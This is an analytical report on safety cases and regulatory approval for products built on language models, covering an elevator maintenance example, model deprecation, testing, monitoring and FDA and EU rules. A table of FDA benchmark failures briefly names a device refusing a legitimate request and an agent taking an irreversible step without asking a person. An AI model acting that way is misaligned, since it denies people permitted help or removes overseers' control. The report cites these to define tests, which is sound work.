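The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Neither side has strong data. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that robust evidence for the method is lacking, and say that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible.

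### A worked case: summaries of elevator maintenance records

Suppose a company makes 10,000 maintenance visits to elevators each year. Before each visit, a language model summarises the elevator's past reports for the technician. About 500 of the records contain a sign of a dangerous defect, such as two reports, months apart, that the car moved before its doors had closed. The main hazard is that the model omits the sign and the technician then misses the defect. These figures are invented.

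The top claim is that faulty summaries leave at most one dangerous defect a year undetected. It rests on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded use:** technicians use the summary only to prepare, and complete the same inspection checklist as before | Written procedure, restricted software and usage logs | Managers use clean summaries to shorten or cancel visits |
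| **Tested error rate:** the model omits at most 1% of the signs | No omissions in 400 realistic records with known signs | Real records contain abbreviations that the tests lacked, or the software retrieves another elevator's records |
| **Reviewer performance:** technicians notice at least half of the omissions | A trial with planted omissions and normal time limits | Technicians are too busy to open the full record |
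| **Independent limit on harm:** the checklist reveals at least 90% of the defects | A trial on elevators with known defects, using summaries that omit the signs | A clean summary makes technicians hurry, or the defect comes and goes |
| **Monitoring:** the company detects a rise in errors and stops using the tool in time | Regular tests with planted signs, and an investigation of each dangerous defect | Errors rise only in a kind of record that the tests do not cover |

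If *N* is the number of records with a sign, *p* the share of signs omitted, *m* the share of omissions that technicians miss and *h* the share of defects that the checklist fails to reveal, the number of undetected defects is

*D* = *N* × *p* × *m* × *h*

With the limits in the table, this gives 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 a year, or one every four years. The elevator's own brakes and door locks may still prevent an injury.

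Reviewer performance is the weakest sub-claim because, as with summaries of patients' notes, the reader can find an omission only by checking the full record. A sensible company would therefore check whether the safety case holds without this sub-claim. If technicians notice no omissions, *D* rises to 0.5, and the top claim still holds.

A defeater in the fourth row is more serious. Suppose 100 of the 500 signs concern intermittent faults, which the checklist never reveals because the elevator works normally during the visit. The model omits one of these signs a year, and that defect goes undetected. It omits four of the other 400 signs a year, which adds 0.4 undetected defects. The total is 1.4 a year without credit for the technicians, so the top claim fails.

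The company could defend the claim by assuming that technicians notice half of the omissions, which would bring the total down to 0.7, but the whole case would then depend on its weakest sub-claim. A better option is to have ordinary software list every door or brake fault code from the past two years beside the summary. If this list reveals 80% of the intermittent faults, the total falls to 0.6 even if technicians notice no omissions on their own.

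The next difficulty is deciding how confident to be in the whole case. Even if the company is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims that remain without the reviewer sub-claim, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. For some sub-claims, the 95% would itself be a guess. A trial can put an upper limit on an error rate, but it can't show how likely the engineers are to have overlooked a hazard.

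Habli and colleagues deal with this by attaching separate "confidence arguments" to important points in the case. For the elevators, one would explain who searched for hazards, what method they used and why the search was good enough. This makes the doubt visible without reducing it to a number. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, also examine where the uncertainty in such arguments comes from, and claim only that their proposed extensions may narrow the gaps.

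### Products that outlast their models

Elevators and airliners often stay in service for 25 years or more, much longer than hosted language models remain available. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI tells customers that they can expect it to retire older models and that software relying on its models "may need occasional updates to keep working".

OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove six dated versions of its models on 11 December, according to the technical site Private DevOps. One of them, the GPT-5 version of 7 August 2025, will have lasted 16 months. At that rate, an elevator company would have to replace the model 18 times in 25 years.

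Anthropic's policy in *Model deprecations* is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic lists several current models as retiring "not sooner than September 1, 2027", so an integrator that chose one of them in October 2026 could count on less than 11 months of use. The company says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It has promised to preserve the old weights and hopes to offer past models again, but customers have no access to the preserved weights and so can't run a product on them.

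Notice can be shorter elsewhere. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists OpenAI's minimum notice as three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, with less if there is a safety or legal problem. The cloud host DigitalOcean normally gives 14 days, though it may follow the provider's schedule for commercial models.

These periods may be too short to gather the evidence again. If the elevator company needs two weeks for testing, eight for trials with technicians and four for an independent assessment, the whole process takes 98 days. With 60 days' notice, the company would be without an approved model for more than five weeks.

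Planning ahead is also risky because the recommended replacement can change. When OpenAI announced the retirement of an image model in June 2026, it recommended GPT Image 2 as the replacement. Another edition of its retirement list, with the same notice and shutdown dates, recommends two versions of GPT Image 2.6. An integrator already testing GPT Image 2 might have to decide whether to start again.

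### Version pinning covers more than the model's name

Providers often sell a model under both a dated name and an alias, a general name that may later point to a newer version, so an integrator has to pin the dated name. After OpenAI announced it would retire a dated version of GPT-5 mini, a customer asked on the company's forum, in *Clarification needed*, whether switching to the alias would be a safe way to migrate. Switching might keep the software running, but the safety case would then cover a model that could change without a new assessment.

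A cloud platform can also replace a model automatically. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o customers from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the old version's retirement. Such upgrades keep an office chatbot running, but in a safety-critical product an interruption may be safer than an unassessed model, if staff can do the work without the model.

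The integrator has to hold more than the model constant, because a change to the system prompt, the temperature, the retrieval software or the provider's filters could also alter the answers. The integrator should give the complete configuration a version number and record that number with every output, so that investigators can tell which configuration produced a faulty summary.

### Testing a replacement

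Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For a language model, the integrator should compare individual answers as well as the overall score. Suppose the old model omits 10 signs in 1,000 test records and the new one omits five. If the old model correctly reported four of those five, the upgrade has introduced four new failures, and technicians may have learned to look only for the old ones.

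The integrator also needs fresh test records and a new reviewer trial, since the old miss rate may not hold for the new model.

The old model's service record does not carry over to the new model either. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "bootstrapping" for gradually building confidence in a conventional system. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no faults, *n* hours of failure-free testing justify expecting about 10*n* more hours without failure. Ten thousand hours of testing can then support a first year of 100,000 hours of operation across all copies, and that year's experience helps to support the next.

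Bootstrapping requires strong confidence at the start and a future that resembles the past. A language model does not offer that initial confidence, and once it is replaced, past operation is no longer a good guide to the future. If the elevator company has used one model for a year without trouble, it has good evidence about its checklist and procedures but little about the next model.

When the new version passes, the company can introduce it at one depot before the others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers, as a reason to treat the distribution of updates as a separate hazard. A regulator may also agree in advance to a plan for specified changes, so that each one would not need a new approval.

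The company also needs a plan for rolling back to the last approved version. With a hosted model, this works only until the provider shuts that version down. After that, the fallback is for technicians to read the full records, so they need to stay in practice and have enough time to do it.

### Monitoring in service and triggers for withdrawal

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking "safety performance indicators", which measure whether the smaller claims in a safety case still hold, so that engineers can be warned of a problem before anyone is hurt. For a self-driving car, the critical claim might be that it won't hit pedestrians, and a smaller one that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

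The elevator company can't wait for accidents either. Each quarter, it could insert known signs into copies of 100 recent records, run them through the live system, and stop using the tool if it omits four or more of the signs. A model that omits 1% of signs would reach that limit by chance in about 2% of quarters. If the omission rate rose to 5%, the company would have a 74% chance of noticing in the first quarter and a 93% chance within two.

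It should decide on its response to each warning before the tool goes into service:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model without notice | Stop using summaries until the new version has passed all the tests |
| Four or more omissions in 100 planted records | Stop using summaries and find the cause |
| Technicians begin to finish the checklist much faster | Check whether they are skipping items |
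| A dangerous defect comes to light after a summary omitted it | Search other records for similar omissions |

Managers may be reluctant to stop a tool that saves money, so the person responsible for safety should be able to stop it without their approval.

Finding and repairing individual faults may not make a language model much safer. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers would have seen essentially all of the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second.

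A language model that receives free text may be more like the second system, with a huge number of rare wordings that cause errors. The company could repair every omission it finds and still see failures almost as often. Monitoring is therefore more useful for deciding when to withdraw the tool than for proving that it is getting safer.

### Contract terms

An integrator that relies on a hosted model should try to negotiate terms that protect the evidence in its safety case:

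- **No unannounced changes.** The provider keeps the dated version, its filters and its default settings fixed.
- **Enough notice.** The notice period is at least as long as the integrator needs to test and approve a replacement, and both versions remain available during that time.
- **No early termination.** Anthropic's standard terms let it end the contract on 30 days' notice, so a 60-day retirement policy is little help unless the contract also limits termination.
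- **Fault reports.** The provider tells the integrator promptly about errors that other customers have found, with examples it can reproduce.
- **Records and access.** The provider keeps logs long enough for an investigation, lets the integrator publish safety test results, and gives confidential development records to the regulator, for example through a master file.
- **A way to continue.** If the provider retires the model or goes out of business, a third party holding the weights releases them to the integrator.

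A small company may not be able to get these terms. Its safety case then has to assume that the model could become unavailable at short notice, and the product has to remain safe without it.

### What local hosting buys and costs

An integrator that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself avoids many of these problems. No provider can withdraw the model from the integrator's computers. The integrator can keep a copy for the life of the product, return to an earlier version years later, and rerun the exact configuration if a regulator investigates an accident.

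A company that runs the model on its own hardware also takes on work that the provider used to do. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes two bytes, plus memory for the conversation. The company has to buy suitable processors, secure them and keep spares. In ten years, identical processors may be impossible to find, and new ones may round numbers differently, so even an unchanged model would need regression tests. Security updates to the surrounding software also need testing.

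The integrator has to find and handle faults in the model, perhaps without help from the provider. It may also have to choose a less capable model, because providers do not publish the weights of many of their best ones.

The safety case can go out of date even if neither the model nor the hardware changes. A model frozen in 2026 won't have learned about a door mechanism introduced in 2032, and by then technicians may describe faults in different words. The elevator company would have to keep adding new kinds of record to its tests and eventually replace the model anyway. With local hosting, it can choose when to replace the model and finish testing its replacement before switching off the old one.

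## What have regulators and certification bodies accepted so far?

For most safety-critical products, a regulator or accredited body must accept the safety case. Public records contain very few decisions on products that use language models, and the clearest ones concern medicine. In those cases, the authority approved a finished product for a stated use. No authority appears to have certified a general-purpose model.

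### Prof. Valmed: a European certificate for one product

Prof. Valmed answers doctors' clinical questions using a general-purpose language model and a curated collection of medical sources. Its manufacturer obtained a CE mark for it in 2025 as a class IIb medical device.

A CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European law. For a class IIb device, the manufacturer must first satisfy a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to examine such products. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and assesses the technical documentation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Prof. Valmed's class IIb status is therefore based on how much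 harm its errors could do and doesn't measure how often it makes them.

The approval covers the product, including any controls the manufacturer has put around the model. Another company that builds a medical assistant on the same model has to go through the approval process from the beginning.

The curated sources probably make such a product easier to assess. The manufacturer can review each document, record its version and remove it when the medical advice changes, which it can't do with a model's training data. But the model can still misread a good source, and doctors who used the assistant CORA often gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. Notified bodies do not publish their assessments of class IIb software, so outsiders can't tell which evidence Prof. Valmed's assessment relied on.

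### UpDoc: a dose calculator that holds a conversation

American records are more informative. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. The FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose".

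A clinician sets up the treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking to a program called the UpDoc Agent. Other software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan. Each adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom the plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

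The company supplied software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but did no clinical testing. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it also documented how the product's intended use traced to the software's functions. A developer can do this for a dose calculator, but can't trace a language model's intended use to its weights.

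### Did the FDA clear a language model?

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. But the law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device with patient-facing large language models.

After the FDA released its August discussion paper on generative AI, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised one that uses generative AI. The two statements can't both be true if taken literally.

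Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers that UpDoc has "conversation on the outside" and a fixed protocol inside. It bases this on a January 2024 report that UpDoc used several language models, including GPT-4, and on company patents in which a model collects information while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. It concedes that the June announcement might refer to a later clearance that was not yet public. The evidence is therefore weaker than the word "Confirmed" in the title suggests. Innolitics is a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, so it has an interest in showing that such products can be cleared.

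The cleared version may have contained no language model, or it may have contained one that the FDA did not count because the model only gathered data and the regulated function was the calculation. The public record does not show which. In either case, the FDA accepted a dose calculator whose rules a clinician sets, so the clearance is not a precedent for letting a model choose the treatment.

### What the fixed calculation cannot catch

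If a language model collects the patient's data, a calculator with fixed rules prevents an invented dose, but it can still calculate the wrong dose from incorrect data. Innolitics makes the same point and considers the main risk to be that the model extracts or passes on the wrong information.

Suppose a patient's target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL and the plan uses the average of three morning readings. All three are 118, but the agent hears one "one-eighteen" as "one-eighty". The average rises from 118 to about 139, above the range, so the calculator recommends more insulin. If the current dose is 20 units, the default limit allows up to 24. The limit keeps the effect of a single mistake small, but repeated mistakes could keep raising the dose until it reaches the clinician's maximum.

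A missed symptom could be worse, because the lock never triggers if the patient mentions feeling shaky last night and the agent does not record it. Having the agent read every number back for confirmation won't reveal a remark it ignored. The integrator would need to measure how often the agent fails to record symptoms mentioned in realistic conversations, including those with people who are tired, confused or hard to understand.

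### A change plan with narrow limits

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc, which lists changes the manufacturer may make later without a new application and the tests each change must pass. The changes include new insulin products, a different maximum configurable dose and new ways to enter data. The modified software must keep its "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and imported data must match manually entered values exactly.

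These criteria suit ordinary software, but a replacement language model could not meet them because it will word some answers differently and may interpret some remarks differently. Replacing a model is not among the listed changes, so the company would have to assess the replacement under its normal change procedure and decide whether to apply to the FDA again.

The plan allows patient instructions and the app's screens to appear in Spanish or Mandarin. For a conventional program, this change is mostly translation. But if patients could also speak Mandarin to the agent, the agent would receive a new kind of input with its own error rate.

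### Ways to reach patients without an approval

MedTech Dive describes several other ways generative AI has come close to FDA-regulated medicine, and these are easy to mistake for approvals.

The FDA has given "breakthrough designation" to a few products, including tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, made by Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. This designation speeds up contact with the agency during development and review, but it does not give a company permission to sell the product.

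A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. People are already using the product, but the pilot is meant to gather evidence that does not exist yet, so participation does not mean that the regulator has accepted the product.

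Other products fall outside the rules altogether. In 2024 the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a generative feature that gives personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because no company wants to go first. The number of language models in hospitals is therefore poor evidence of what the FDA would accept in a medical device.

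### Certificates for organisations

Some certificates apply to a company rather than a product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to control its AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification to this standard.

An integrator can use this as modest evidence that a provider has orderly procedures. Checking that a company assesses its risks every year does not show whether its model confuses milligrams with micrograms. The Johner Institute's warning about IEC 62304 certificates also applies here.

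Assessment companies such as BSI and TÜV SÜD carry out both mandatory and voluntary assessments, which are easy to confuse. As notified bodies, they examine medical devices under European law, and a manufacturer can't sell a class IIb device without this examination. They also sell voluntary assessments, including audits against ISO/IEC 42001. A voluntary certificate may carry the same logo, but it doesn't authorize the sale of a device. Before relying on one, an integrator should find out what the assessor examined, which version, against which criteria, and whether the relevant regulator takes the certificate into account.

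### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's most detailed thinking on language models so far is in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes, so a manufacturer can't claim compliance with it.

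Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a full account of the FDA's 30-page paper and its 26 questions. The FDA starts from the principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The evaluation would cover the final device as patients or doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on.

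This resembles the aviation practice of approving software as part of an aircraft. It also means a provider could not get its model approved once and then sell it to every device manufacturer as a certified part.

### A risk grid without numbers

The FDA would place each function on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from providing information that does not point to any action, to providing information that directs a person to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting autonomously. The second is how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output.

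Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the device takes no action itself, and so is advising on adjustments to long-acting insulin. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

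The FDA also does not treat an instruction as less directive because it adds "talk to your doctor." The agency would consider realistic conversations from start to finish, because one that begins with general information may end up telling the patient what to do. Caution alone would not earn a device a good result, since sending every patient to the emergency department also does harm.

The grid has no failure rates, unlike the safety integrity levels for industrial plant. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA does not state how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. It adds that a developer still can't tell from the grid whether a given function counts as a medical device.

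### An examination modelled on medical training

Nobody can test a generative device on everything that patients might type. The FDA notes that doctors can't be tested on every case either, so they are examined on a sample, supervised, and continually assessed in practice. The agency suggests a similar "competency-based" approach for these devices.

The first stage is benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and a manufacturer would use those relevant to its device:

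| Group | What the tests would cover | Examples of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and admitting uncertainty | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse; refusing a legitimate request |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early; ignoring kidney function when calculating a dose |
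| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated or reworded questions, and across groups of patients | Changing the advice when the same facts come in a different order |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, using other software, and stopping for approval | Taking an irreversible step without asking a person |

Several of these address weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss, such as sensitivity to wording. The FDA also recognises that public test questions may be in a model's training data, have become too easy, or not represent real patients. Manufacturers would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of the device's manufacturer and the model's developer, and the FDA indicates that the same would apply to a language model used as a judge.

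A commercially independent model judge may still make the same mistakes as the device, so that independence is not enough. Innolitics recommends checking the judge against a subset of answers that people have judged. This would estimate the judge's miss rate, provided the subset contains enough dangerous errors.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would show whether good test results carry over to real care. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

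1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care, record its outputs and hide them from the staff. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handles real cases.
5. Study it prospectively in care, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Shadow deployment looks especially useful for an integrator with no access to development records. It uses real inputs in their real proportions, which a benchmark can't guarantee, and a wrong answer can't hurt anyone because nobody in the clinic sees the outputs. For the same reason, it can't show how often a doctor would accept a wrong answer. A manufacturer that relies on a doctor's review still needs a separate experiment to measure that.

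Not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. Matching a median clinician on average would be reassuring only if the device's errors are also similarly severe. A device could make as many errors as a doctor and still make one that no doctor would make, such as giving a baby an adult's dose.

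### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics considers monitoring after launch the most important idea in the paper, and has argued for it since 2024. A study before launch examines one version of the device on one group of patients, whereas monitoring covers the device as people use it. Monitoring can also detect when the provider changes the model without notice, for example by running the same tests every night. Innolitics also openly acknowledges the commercial appeal, because gathering evidence before launch costs money that a small company has not yet earned, and can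 bankrupt it.

But monitoring may find dangerous advice only after a patient has received it. Suppose a device holds 50,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one out of 1,000. Clinicians review 200 random conversations a month and recognise every error they see. On average, they would find the first error after five months, when about 250 patients would already have received dangerous advice. Reviewing 3,000 conversations in shadow deployment would have given the company a 95% chance of finding at least one such error before launch.

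Reviewing 200 conversations a month for 15 months takes as much work as reviewing 3,000 at once. The exchange therefore makes most sense for functions low on the grid, or for problems that appear only in use. It makes little sense for dangerous errors that a manufacturer could have found beforehand with the same amount of work.

### Changes to somebody else's model

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how device manufacturers should detect and evaluate a model provider's updates. Covington mentions contract terms and technical controls as possible answers.

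For changes in general, the FDA is considering options that range from records in the manufacturer's own quality system to authorisation before each change. A change control plan like UpDoc's falls between these. The FDA suggests that a modified device could be retested on the same benchmarks. A new language model could pass that test, but not one that required identical outputs. The plan would also need to limit new errors, because the total score can hide them.

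### A confidential file for foundation models

The FDA also asks about a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", which would extend its existing master files to general-purpose models. Device manufacturers could cite a file in their applications if the model developer gave permission. The FDA's list of possible contents includes the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its safeguards, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

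In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the files that drug regulators keep on gel capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a language model behaves differently in every product, whereas a capsule does the same job in every drug. Filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use. Device manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

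This idea comes closest of the FDA's ideas to solving the problem of access. But if the device manufacturer never sees the file, it can't use the list of known failures in its hazard analysis. An FDA reviewer might know that a model confuses two insulin products when the company building an insulin app does not. The list of failures and the notices of updates would be more useful if device manufacturers received them too, with only the architecture and training data kept confidential.

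Providers may also have little reason to take part. The FDA itself refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for the largest AI companies, and a file listing a model's failures could become evidence in a lawsuit. Innolitics hopes that some developers will use disclosure to attract medical customers.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

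One of the most detailed responses is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber represents device manufacturers and providers of foundation models, among others. It supports the two axes in principle but finds the line between informing and directing a patient too vague. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples because two companies might otherwise classify similar devices differently. It also worries that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the risks.

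The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because a general label could suggest that a device has human-like abilities. It wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions instead. The objection has a good technical basis. An examiner who watches a doctor calculate ten doses correctly can reasonably expect the eleventh to be right, because people who understand a calculation rarely get it wrong just because the question is reworded. A language model that gets ten right may still fail on a reworded question. The FDA's tests with reworded questions would reduce this problem, but comparing models with doctors still encourages more confidence than a sample of correct answers justifies.

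The Chamber's argument about human review is less convincing. It asks the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before the clinical decision, and not to treat patient-facing functions as riskier merely because patients use them. But doctors in experiments missed many of a model's errors, so human review should count as a safeguard only to the extent that the measured miss rate supports.

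Some people outside the industry want more supervision. Before the comment period ended, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because vendors do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of general chatbots, whether or not their makers market them for health.

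Formal guidance may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, a plan in 2021 and the main guidance after that. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and approved the first change control plans as early as 2020. Integrators may therefore learn more from the next few clearances than from the next policy paper.

Congress could also change the rules. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft was released for comment and has no legal force.

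### Aviation, cars, industry and nuclear power

Authorities in other industries are mostly still making proposals. EASA published proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025 and a concept paper in June 2026, neither of which approves a product.

EASA has built its approach around "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions in which a trained system must work, shows that the training data represents those conditions, and documents the training. This suits a network trained to recognise runways. Integrators of an off-the-shelf language model did not choose its training data and usually can't examine it, so they would struggle to supply this evidence even where the rules allowed such a model in principle.

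The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with uses where a failure does less harm. A frozen language model would belong to the first kind. The roadmap is a plan of work, and applicants can't use it as a means of compliance as they can DO-178C.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 gives carmakers a common vocabulary and a structure for their safety arguments, but following it does not count as vehicle approval.

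ISO and its sister body IEC are also drafting ISO/IEC 22440, on AI and functional safety across industries. The drafts build on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, engineers can apply the existing safety standards. In the second, those standards don't fully apply, but engineers can identify other properties and methods that would make the system safe enough. In the third, they can't identify such properties and methods. A general-purpose language model that performs a safety function itself would be hard to place in any class but the third. A model behind a certified checker is a much easier case, because the checker performs the safety function.

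Nuclear regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in 2024. They offered considerations for developers but did not approve any system.

### Duties along the supply chain in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act could give integrators better access to information. It requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand each model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation must cover, among other things, the model's architecture, what is needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

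The documentation the Act requires resembles a data sheet more than a development record. It would help an integrator choose a model and plan tests, but it need not include a trace from requirements to behaviour or a continually updated list of known faults. Free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator that downloads an open model to keep its version fixed may therefore be entitled to less information than a customer of a hosted service.

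A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight under Article 14. Suppliers of components for the system must agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs. An integrator could use this provision when negotiating with a model's provider, though the Act leaves much of the detail to the contract.

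An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety laws cover.
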